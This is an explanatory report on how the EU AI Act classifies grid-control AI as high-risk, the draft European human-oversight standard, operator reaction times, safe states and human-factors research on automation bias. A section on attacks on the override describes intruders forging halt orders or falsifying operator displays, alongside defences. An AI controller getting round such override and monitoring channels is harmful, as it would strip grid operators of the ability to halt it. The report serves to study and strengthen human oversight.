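The Commission excludes the imbalance forecasting system from the high-risk category because a faulty forecast would not be a "direct" cause of harm. It accepts that such a forecast could mislead the grid company and traders, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but other events would have to come between the error and the harm. For instance, people would have to act on the wrong forecast, and the reserves would have to fail to make up the difference.

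There is a good argument for drawing the line about here. Almost any calculation in a control room can contribute to a blackout, so a test that counted every indirect effect would make nearly all of the room's software high-risk. But the Commission takes the word "directly" from recital 55. The definition in Article 3(14) does not contain it, and the definition's test of consequences could support a wider reading.

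### Two anomaly detectors

The two anomaly-detection examples are hard to tell apart. Both systems search for unusual patterns in data from an operating grid and report to people. The high-risk system is used for "monitoring and supporting decision-making in relation to critical functions", while the other provides, for example, a basis for "future improvements in operating the power grid".

Timing may not fully explain the difference. A decision to shut something down may be urgent, whereas an engineer can study last month's anomalies at leisure. But the Commission says that a detector used "when operating electricity grids" also lacks a direct safety function if its purpose is to have an operator check the anomalies. An operator would presumably check the high-risk detector's findings too, since that system only supports decisions.

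The outage-warning example fits badly with the idea that the subject of the decisions might matter more, even though load distribution, stability and shutdown are critical in a way that routine improvements are not. The tool warns the control room about a developing incident, and the operator may respond by switching loads, which is surely a decision about load distribution. The Commission excludes the tool because it is a precaution among other safety measures, is not essential for safe operation and does not act by itself. It adds that a false warning would not create an outage.

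That last argument leaves out the possibility that the tool will fail to warn of a real outage. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission classifies an AI system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, partly because a failure could leave an impending collapse undetected. It describes the bridge system as an additional safeguard, comparable to an emergency button, that is not needed to manage the bridge. Yet for the outage-warning tool, the draft treats being an additional safeguard as a reason against high-risk status.

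A tool can be high-risk even if it only provides information. The Commission lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as high-risk, although the sensor does not open or close valves.

The Commission could answer that a control room has contingency analysis, ordinary alarms and relays to catch what the warning tool misses, while a bridge may have no other safeguard. Whether another safeguard would catch the error is a reasonable criterion. But the answer will differ between control rooms, and the draft assumes that every control room has a safeguard that would catch it.

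### When a person makes the final decision

As a general rule, the Commission says that human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system falls under an Annex III use. Oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status, so it cannot be a way to avoid it. Yet the operator's role is part of the Commission's reasoning for excluding outage warnings and one kind of anomaly detection.

The two positions are partly compatible. Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, and informing an operator is a different purpose from operating a breaker. Leaving the decision to a person doesn't by itself take a tool out of the high-risk class, because the high-risk anomaly detector also supports human decisions. In borderline cases, though, the operator's presence seems to keep a tool out of the class. The operator then loses Article 14's protection against a badly designed tool, because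 the provider need not enable operators to understand the tool's limitations or remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 itself mentions systems that give recommendations for human decisions, so the legislators evidently expected some advisory tools to be high-risk.

Suppose an outage-warning tool has caught every problem for two years. Operators who used to scan the voltage trends every few minutes may now do so less often. When the tool eventually misses a problem, the operator is still formally in charge but has little reason to look for it. The provider may have correctly treated the operator as an independent safeguard when it classified the tool, but that assumption may no longer hold two years later. How often this happens is an empirical question that the Commission's examples do not address.

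The exceptions in Article 6(3) treat human involvement more carefully. A provider can exempt a system that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III if its intended task is one of the following:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of a completed human activity;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
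- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly, and none is available to a system that profiles people. An exempted system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A tool that supplies general background information may qualify as preparatory, but one that produces a specific recommendation does not, because it plays "a decisive role" even when a person makes the decision. A provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

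McCann FitzGerald expects the exceptions to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects it does more than these minor tasks. This makes the safety-component test more important. A provider that wants an exemption must assess its system against Article 6(3), where a specific recommendation counts as influential. A provider that concludes its system is not a safety component never has to make that assessment, so an influential tool can fall outside the high-risk rules at this earlier stage.

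Some laws still apply to AI tools that are not high-risk. Grid companies must monitor their grids and run contingency analysis whatever software they use. Article 4 requires measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use any AI system, although the 2026 amendment made clear that companies need not guarantee a particular level. The Florence School of Regulation says that EU product liability law now covers software, but that national rules govern claims for harm that law does not cover, such as damage to the grid from a malfunctioning AI system. None of these rules requires a provider to design a tool that people can effectively oversee.

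### A forecaster, a recommender and a controller

Three hypothetical systems show where the test gives a clear answer. Each uses machine learning and is operated by a designated transmission company.

The forecaster, which predicts the next day's demand in each region, is not high-risk because it closely matches one of the Commission's examples of systems that are not. It could become high-risk if its predictions fed straight into a controller, because the Commission treats several AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision. This rule keeps providers from dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. A forecaster that the company buys and uses separately would still not be high-risk.

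The recommender looks for overloads and proposes switching actions, which an operator accepts or rejects. TenneT, the Dutch transmission system operator, has a real tool of this kind, GridOptions. None of the Commission's examples covers this kind of tool. If the provider's stated purpose is to prevent overloads that could damage lines or cause outages, there is a good case for classifying the recommender as a safety component. It would also resemble the high-risk detector that supports decisions on load distribution.

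But the provider might present the system as a way to spend less on redispatch, which is performance optimisation. Whether it counts as high-risk would then depend on whether a bad proposal would endanger people. That depends on whether the operator has the time and an independent simulation to check the proposal.

The stronger view is that a recommender meant to keep the grid secure is high-risk. The Commission treats specific recommendations as decisive when it interprets Article 6(3), so it would be strange to treat them as harmless when deciding what a safety component is. A provider that disagreed could still cite the outage-warning example, and no court has settled the question.

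The controller switches lines by itself, and a malfunction could overload other lines or disconnect consumers before anyone noticed. It therefore meets the test of consequences even if its provider sells it as an efficiency measure. The Commission's road-traffic examples support this. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk. So is a traffic control system whose key advantage is better traffic flow, because a malfunction could cause collisions or hold up ambulances. A tool that only analyses traffic and does not directly trigger changes is not high-risk. A provider could still dispute the classification of a controller with a very limited range of action, such as one that switches a single reactor within tight voltage limits.

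A company could turn the controller into a recommender by adding a button that an operator must press. If the operator has ten seconds to decide and presses it every time, the risk has hardly changed. An authority that took the Commission's general rule seriously would disregard the button, but the company could cite the electricity examples to argue otherwise.

### Adoption and responses

The consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 June 2026, but the Commission extended it to 23 July, according to its notice, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Florence School of Regulation expected the final version by the end of 2026, and there was no sign of its adoption by early December. No grid company seems to have published its response, so it is not clear what they asked for.

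Lawmakers thought the original definition of a safety component too broad, but the Florence School of Regulation reports that stakeholders and researchers often call it too narrow, because it could leave uses such as managing consumers' electricity demand outside the high-risk rules. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that narrowing the definition further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported braking. They are concerned with machinery, which the amendment moved to a separate set of rules, but the Act uses the same definition for power grids.

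The Commission published its draft two months before the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal. In the final version, it will have to reconcile its "direct safety function" reasoning with Article 6(1b), under which dangerous consequences are enough. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, advises providers to check whether systems they previously classified as safety components still meet the definition.

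McCann FitzGerald explains that systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A privately owned grid company that installed a learned controller in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14, unless retraining it counted as a significant change in design.

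## The draft European standard on human oversight

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand, override and halt a high-risk system. The article does not specify how quickly an override must work, or how a provider could prove that anyone would use it in time. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, prEN 18229-3, to put these duties into engineering terms.

### What a harmonised standard does

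A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee of experts from industry, society and academia. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that an authority that thinks the system breaks the law has to prove it. The presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

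Providers don't have to use the standard, but those that design oversight in their own way must show that it complies with the AI Act without relying on the presumption of conformity.

The presumption would also not affect a grid company's own duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requests specifications mainly for requirements that providers must meet. The oversight standard has to cover every element of Article 14, but the request does not extend to Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign competent staff. A controller could therefore fully meet the standard while the company using it broke the law by leaving an untrained person in charge.

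International bodies are also working on human oversight. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft called ISO/IEC DIS 42105, which was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. Following the international guidance would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission allows a harmonised standard to build on an international one only if both are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. It asked for a new standard on quality management because an existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, had different goals and definitions.

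### A late draft

After CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline, their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. To meet it, a small group of experts was to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

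The committee also changed how it divided the work during drafting. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by the German electrical engineering association, described a single document on logging, transparency and oversight. By March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian standards listing, showed a separate third part on transparency and oversight. On 7 August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) announced a draft that covers only oversight. Germans could comment on it until 7 October, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

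Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the quality management standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, about three months later. If the oversight standard takes as long, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it by the end of August 2027 for the presumption of conformity to exist when the high-risk duties begin on 2 December. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027.

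DIN publishes the draft's table of contents free of charge but sells the text, at prices from €105.20, so the public can see which subjects it covers but must pay to read what it requires. In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but this draft does not yet have that status. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

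### The structure of the draft

The table pairs subjects from DIN's table of contents with illustrative questions about a grid controller. The questions are not part of the draft.

| Subject in the draft | Question for a grid controller |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How soon after a bad switching order would a line trip? |
| Overload and conflict | Could the operator still respond if ten alarms arrived together? |
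| Limitations on residual risk, under deployer-implemented measures | How much danger may the provider leave to the grid company's staff? |
| Awareness of automation bias, and testing for it | Would operators notice a plausible but wrong plan? |
| Interpretation of outputs | Can operators see which overload a plan would relieve? |
| Safe state transition | In what condition is the grid after the controller stops? |

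The draft has headings for three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In the ordinary sense of the term, engineers carry out a retrospective review when they go through last month's switching orders. They cannot undo an outage, but they can tighten the controller's limits before the next one. Alert-triggered intervention requires less attention than continuous monitoring, but it fails if the alarm does not detect the fault. Someone who monitors continuously might notice a problem that nobody had designed an alarm for. However, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching.

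The three kinds do not include prior approval. Only one heading clearly concerns holding back an output until someone has reviewed it, and it is in the part on biometric identification. This fits the reading that Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. The headings also refer to interpreting outputs rather than a system's reasoning, which gives some support to the narrower view of the article. But headings are weak evidence, and the committee may still change the text.

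The draft lists four functions for intervening: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. An operator can easily disregard a proposed plan by not carrying it out. Overriding an automatic controller is harder. If the operator closes a breaker, the controller may open it again when it recalculates two minutes later, unless the override also locks the controller out. The speed of reversal depends on the equipment, and is much quicker for a breaker than for a gas-fired plant that has shut down.

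### Working out whether an operator has time

The draft has one heading on "Reaction timeframe" and another on "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The basic condition for intervening in time is simple:

detection + diagnosis + decision + switching < time until harm

The numbers in this example are invented. A learned controller opens a busbar connection, and the diverted power overloads a line. The line's protection will disconnect it after 10 minutes of overload. An attentive operator sees the alarm after 1 minute and takes 4 minutes to trace the overload to the controller's action. Simulating the remedy and deciding on it takes 2 minutes, and closing the connection takes 1. The total is 8 minutes, which leaves 2 minutes before the line would disconnect.

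| Step (invented times, in minutes) | Attentive operator | Operator busy with another alarm | Operator with a rehearsed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Switching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 3.5 |

The busy operator would be 2 minutes too late. A provider that tested only attentive people would get the wrong answer, and so would one that relied on an average. Detection can also depend on software. If the problem shows up only in a contingency analysis that runs every five minutes, the operator may lose almost five minutes before there is anything to see.

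If the overload were larger and the line tripped after 3 minutes, all three operators would fail to act in time. Someone with a rehearsed remedy who noticed the overload instantly would need 2.5 minutes and might just succeed, but no company should plan on that. If the harm occurred within a tenth of a second, even the switching step would take too long. The last cascade of disconnections in the 2025 Iberian blackout took less than a minute.

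Requiring approval beforehand would let the operator reject the bad order. But a controller often acts because something is already wrong, and waiting for approval may then take too long. If a line will trip in 3 minutes and approval takes 3.5, the approval comes too late for the controller to prevent the outage.

A company could instead bar the controller from actions that might cause harm faster than people can respond. Its engineers would simulate each permitted action, followed by the failure of another line, and remove any action that left the operator less than, say, 12 minutes to respond. This preserves the operator's ability to intervene, but some of the barred actions may be the cheapest or most effective ones. If the company allows those actions anyway, it has to rely on limits, testing and later review instead of real-time intervention, and that may not satisfy Article 14.

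### What a safe state means for a grid

A lift is reasonably safe once it has stopped at a floor and opened its doors, but a power grid has no equivalent safe state, because disconnecting everyone is the harm its operators are trying to prevent. Article 14 requires the AI system, not the grid, to halt in a safe state, and operators can halt a controller without switching off the grid. Whether that halt is safe depends on the condition in which the controller leaves the grid and on who, or what, takes over.

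The simplest design freezes the grid in its present configuration. Suppose the controller stops at two in the afternoon, when two parallel lines carry 450 MW each and each can carry up to 1,000 MW. If one failed, the other would carry 900 MW, which is within its limit. By evening, demand has raised the flow to 600 MW on each line, and the failure of one would put 1,200 MW on the other. The frozen configuration therefore no longer meets the N-1 criterion.

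The controller could return the grid to a standard configuration before stopping. That may take several switching steps, and the grid must be able to survive a failure after each one. The standard configuration may also be unsuitable when two lines are out for maintenance.

Handing control to the operators may not make the grid safer either. Gaube and colleagues note that a safe handover requires the person taking over to be sufficiently aware of the situation. They also describe a dilemma in which using AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it. Operators who have not planned a switching sequence for months may have to plan one during a storm. If the company bought the controller to run its lines closer to their limits, the operators would also take over a grid with less spare capacity than they are used to, without the tool that managed it.

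A simpler automatic controller could take over first, as engineers have arranged for AI-run cooling in data centres. It might follow fixed voltage thresholds and perform less well than the learned controller, but its behaviour would be easier to predict. Engineers would still have to test the switch between controllers, including when a measurement is missing.

For a grid, it makes sense to treat a safe state as one that remains secure long enough for people or a fallback to take over. If operators need 30 minutes to take control, the grid has to meet the N-1 criterion for at least 30 minutes under the expected changes in demand and generation. The controller could check this before every action and reject any that would leave it unable to stop safely. Keeping that margin would sometimes mean the grid carries less power.

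Article 14 does not define "safe state" this way, and a general standard is unlikely to define it for grids. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, published by the British standards body BSI, the draft "is not specific to any particular sector". The Commission's request permits specifications for particular sectors but does not ask for one on electricity. Providers and grid companies will probably have to define the safe state themselves and justify their choice.

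### Checklists and experiments

The Commission's request calls for standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". These are especially important for infrastructure because, under Article 43 of the Act, providers of AI systems used there assess their own compliance without an outside body, and vague criteria would let them decide what counts as compliance.

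A checklist works well for some requirements. An inspector can confirm that the instructions describe the override, measure how long the controller takes to release control, and check whether the log records who ordered the override. The same list can be used for many products at little cost. But finding out whether operators would use the override when they should requires a more expensive study with real overseers, of the kind described in the 2025 position paper on Article 14. Gaube and colleagues think compliance criteria are hard to make testable, and doubt that standard evaluation methods are enough.

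A provider could mix wrong plans with sound ones in a training simulator and count how many of the wrong ones operators accept. A small trial would give only a rough estimate. If operators catch 9 out of 10 wrong plans, the true rate at which they catch them could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than 5%, the provider would need them to catch 59 in a row, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. This calculation assumes that one miss does not make another more likely, but a whole shift may share the same misunderstanding.

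The experiment can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. People who find an error in every fifth plan soon learn to look for errors, but a good controller might produce only one bad plan in six months. AESIA's proposed "forced error mode" could make a test more realistic by inserting deliberate mistakes into ordinary work. On a live grid, however, the company would need a reliable way to stop any mistake an operator accepts from reaching the circuit breakers.

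It is also unclear whom to test. The provider has to design the system before it knows everyone who will oversee it, and a trial with its own engineers would be weak evidence of how a tired operator in a customer's control room would perform. The provider could recruit experienced operators instead, and each grid company could repeat a shorter version of the trial with its own staff. Waiting for real outcomes would be a poor substitute for these trials. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but large blackouts are too rare to show within a few years whether overseers have made a difference.

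The reaction-time calculation can help a provider decide which experiments to fund. If operators have half an hour to reject a plan and their judgement is the main safeguard, the provider should test that judgement. If harm would follow within seconds, the provider should test the controller's limits and fallback, because a study of how carefully operators watch the screen would be of little use.

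### A template for documenting oversight

Before anyone can test oversight, they need to know who is supposed to do what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording this. It contains questions about the task, the AI system, the people using it and their organisation, followed by the same kinds of questions about oversight. Those who fill it in also describe how overseers monitor the system, assess risk, decide and intervene.

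The template separates real-time oversight from two other layers. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over many decisions and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, an operator might block a single switching order from an AI grid controller, an engineer might notice over several weeks that the controller performs badly during maintenance outages, and a compliance officer might require the company to suspend the controller. The layers are roles, so one person may hold more than one.

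For a grid, a template entry such as "The operator monitors the controller" would be too vague. The entry would have to state how old the displayed measurements are, what counts as a dangerous order, and whether the operator may halt the controller without calling a manager. The template also has a field for ways the oversight technology itself might fail, such as by delivering data late.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, applying it showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A control room with two operators on shift could have the same problem. But the trials were documentation exercises and did not measure whether overseers working under a completed template caught more errors, so a completed template is better evidence that oversight was planned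 than that it is effective.

### Attacks on the override

An intruder could misuse the power that an override channel gives over the controller. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight arrangements can become targets, citing a 2025 paper by Ditz and others. Attackers might send a false order to halt the controller or block a genuine one. They could also falsify the measurements on the operator's screen so that the operator overrides a sound decision.

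The danger does not depend on AI. In December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations at Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews had to restore much of the supply by hand.

This argument supports securing the override but only weakly supports leaving it out. A controller without an override would still receive data and software updates, through which an intruder could take it over, and the operators would then have no direct way to stop the controller.

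Ordinary defences for control systems include verifying the identity of anyone who gives an order, keeping the override on a separate network, and providing a physical switch inside the control room. Independent meters make false measurements easier to detect. Requiring a second person to confirm an order protects against a stolen password but slows the response. A company might therefore let one operator restrict or halt the controller, but require two people to widen its limits or turn off its alarms.

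No heading in the oversight draft mentions security. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists a separate cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, which was open for consultation until 30 July. The Commission's request requires the standards to reflect the links between the Act's requirements as far as possible. The override is a clear example of such a link, because some engineers will want it to be quick and easy to reach, while others will want to restrict access to it.

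The security of the override also depends on the safe state it triggers. If halting the controller leaves the grid short of voltage support, an attacker can endanger the grid with one false stop order. With a tested fallback that keeps the grid secure for half an hour, the same order may reduce the company's efficiency without cutting off any consumers.

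## Experiments on how well people oversee machines

An override protects the grid only if operators notice that they need it and can still run the grid without the machine. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades, mostly in laboratories but sometimes in realistic simulators with nuclear operators or pilots.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can make an operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal situations. The operator also loses the daily practice that would help in those situations. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial process plants, but her paper opens by noting that even highly automated electric power networks need people to supervise and adjust them.

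Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshot and oscillated around the target. An operator who has only watched an automated plant for years may have become a beginner again. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

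Taking over also requires an up-to-date understanding of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A grid operator who has not been following a controller's actions would likewise need longer to diagnose a bad switching order.

Research going back to 1950 has found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a voltage controller might use up its last reactors one by one while the voltage on the operator's screen stays normal.

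Bainbridge's best-known objection is that monitoring can be "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Nobody can check them in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. This is a serious problem for a controller that acts every few seconds, but less so for a tool that proposes switching plans, because checking a plan is often easier than finding one.

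The paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of the evidence it cites is mixed. In one study, operators performed worse with computer advice because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better by hand when they controlled a single process, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

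If Bainbridge was right, automating more of the work should improve performance while the system functions and worsen it when the system breaks down. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Several of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 earlier experiments.

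Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that only gathers and analyses information is less automated than one that also chooses an action, and a system that also carries out the action is more automated still. The researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and correlated this ranking with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means that the measure always rose with automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

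| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The losses seemed greatest where systems went from analysing information to choosing actions. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure appears to come from only two experiments. On a grid, the boundary lies between a display that highlights an overload and a tool that selects the switching plan. Rank correlations also don't measure the size of the loss, such as how many extra minutes a grid operator would need.

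In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the pattern applies to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. In the experiment with air traffic controllers, more automation made no significant difference to any measure.

The same two researchers then studied licensed nuclear crews carrying out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that the crews' awareness of the situation rose with automation, and that they did not find the expected decline in how crews handled failures.

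Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. In this experiment, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working. The researchers also measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, they might have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation left them more out of touch with the process.

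The first of these objections is convincing. A stuck valve resembles a line that trips in a storm, and the experiment is good evidence that automation does not necessarily make trained crews worse at handling such faults. But an overseer of AI must also notice when the controller itself opens the wrong breaker, and the nuclear crews never faced that kind of error. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the laboratory results apply to real control rooms.

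### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias can lead operators to follow a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that researchers documented the bias in aviation and other fields long before modern AI. The bias is hard to remove because its technical, psychological and social causes interact.

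Experts can also be misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes one experiment in its review *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the experiment, 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

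The review also mentions an external audit of a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not prove automation bias, since officers should agree with a tool that is nearly always right. The auditors would need to know what the officers did when the tool was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the same difficulty in court, because often nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Grid companies can check this more easily because engineers can rerun past situations in a simulator and see which plans the operators should have rejected.

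People can also trust a machine too little. If a provider warns operators only against over-reliance, the one bias Article 14 names, the operators could reject more good plans as well as more bad ones.

### When a person and a machine do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) carried out the largest test of whether combining people and AI improves results. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they selected 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects.

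To compare different tasks, they expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The table gives their results against the second, stricter standard.

| Experiments | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
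|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance. The last two rows matter more for oversight, because a company usually buys a controller when it expects the machine to outperform its staff. AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so more tasks probably belong in the bottom row now.

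In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that kept the AI's accuracy and the screen layout the same across different tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but the two together were right only 69% of the time.

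Simple arithmetic explains part of the difficulty. Suppose that a machine is right in a share *a* of cases. The overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its sound outputs. Oversight improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × f

If a machine is right 73% of the time and its overseer corrects 90% of its errors, oversight improves accuracy as long as the overseer changes fewer than a third of the correct outputs to wrong ones. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the same oversight helps only if that share is below 1%. As machines improve, overseers therefore need to be much more selective about when they intervene.

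But accuracy may be the wrong measure for a power grid. Suppose 10 of 1,000 switching plans are dangerous, and an operator corrects 9 of them but also replaces 20 sound plans with inferior ones. The share of good plans falls from 99% to 97.9%. Yet if each dangerous plan would have cost €1 million and each needless replacement costs €10,000, the operator has saved €9 million and lost €200,000. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medicine and bail decisions: keeping people involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if they lower average accuracy. Article 14 also aims to reduce risk, so a negative average in these experiments does not show that oversight fails in its purpose.

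The results also varied widely around the average, and almost 98% of that variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The meta-analysis therefore provides little information about any particular control room.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 studies had conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (+0.12), but without feedback they tended to do worse (−0.17). The evidence for this difference is tentative, and no study had varied feedback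 alone.

People and machines can also make separate judgements that are then combined. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different errors that partly cancelled out. A grid company could similarly combine an operator's and a program's estimates of the risk of an overload. It could not average two switching plans, because a mix of the two might disconnect a town, but disagreement between the operator and the program would still be a useful reason to look again.

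### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to the combined performance of humans and AI. According to Berger and colleagues, this average may combine two opposite effects. When people received explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people received both, the pair tended to do better (+0.30), but this estimate is based on only 24 effects and its interval includes zero.

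Experiments that the EDPS cites also had conflicting results on whether explanations help. In one, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, they chose less accurately. In other research, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right.

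These differences may arise because some explanations help people check an answer, while others only make it sound reasonable. "High wind in the north" may accurately explain why a tool proposed opening a breaker, but it gives the operator nothing to test. If the tool instead lists the flows expected on each line afterwards, the operator can compare them with an independent simulation. Explanations may also be least reliable when oversight matters most. The EDPS warns that explanation techniques tend to clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that the system has met a situation it cannot handle.

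Showing operators what the automation is doing has had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it improved performance when the automation controlled individual components, but they could not reproduce the benefit when the automation took over the steps of a procedure. An automated grid controller that plans and carries out a whole switching sequence is closer to procedural automation.

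These findings give little support to AESIA's view that overseers must be able to interpret a system's reasoning. They suggest that an operator with ten minutes benefits more from information that makes a proposal quick to verify, though insight into the reasoning may help engineers who have weeks to study a controller.

### From short tasks to control-room shifts

Many people in these experiments were students or online workers doing an unfamiliar task. Grid operators have long training, work in teams and practise emergencies on simulators. An experienced operator has a much better basis for doubting a switching plan than an online worker has for doubting a verdict on a hotel review, so the size of the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis probably doesn't apply to grid operators.

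Other findings probably carry over. The limits on sustained attention apply even to motivated people, and the radiologists' errors show that professional knowledge does not prevent automation bias. Skills fade without use in any occupation. The condition for a helpful override is arithmetic, so it also holds for experts, although they may correct more errors and spoil fewer sound plans.

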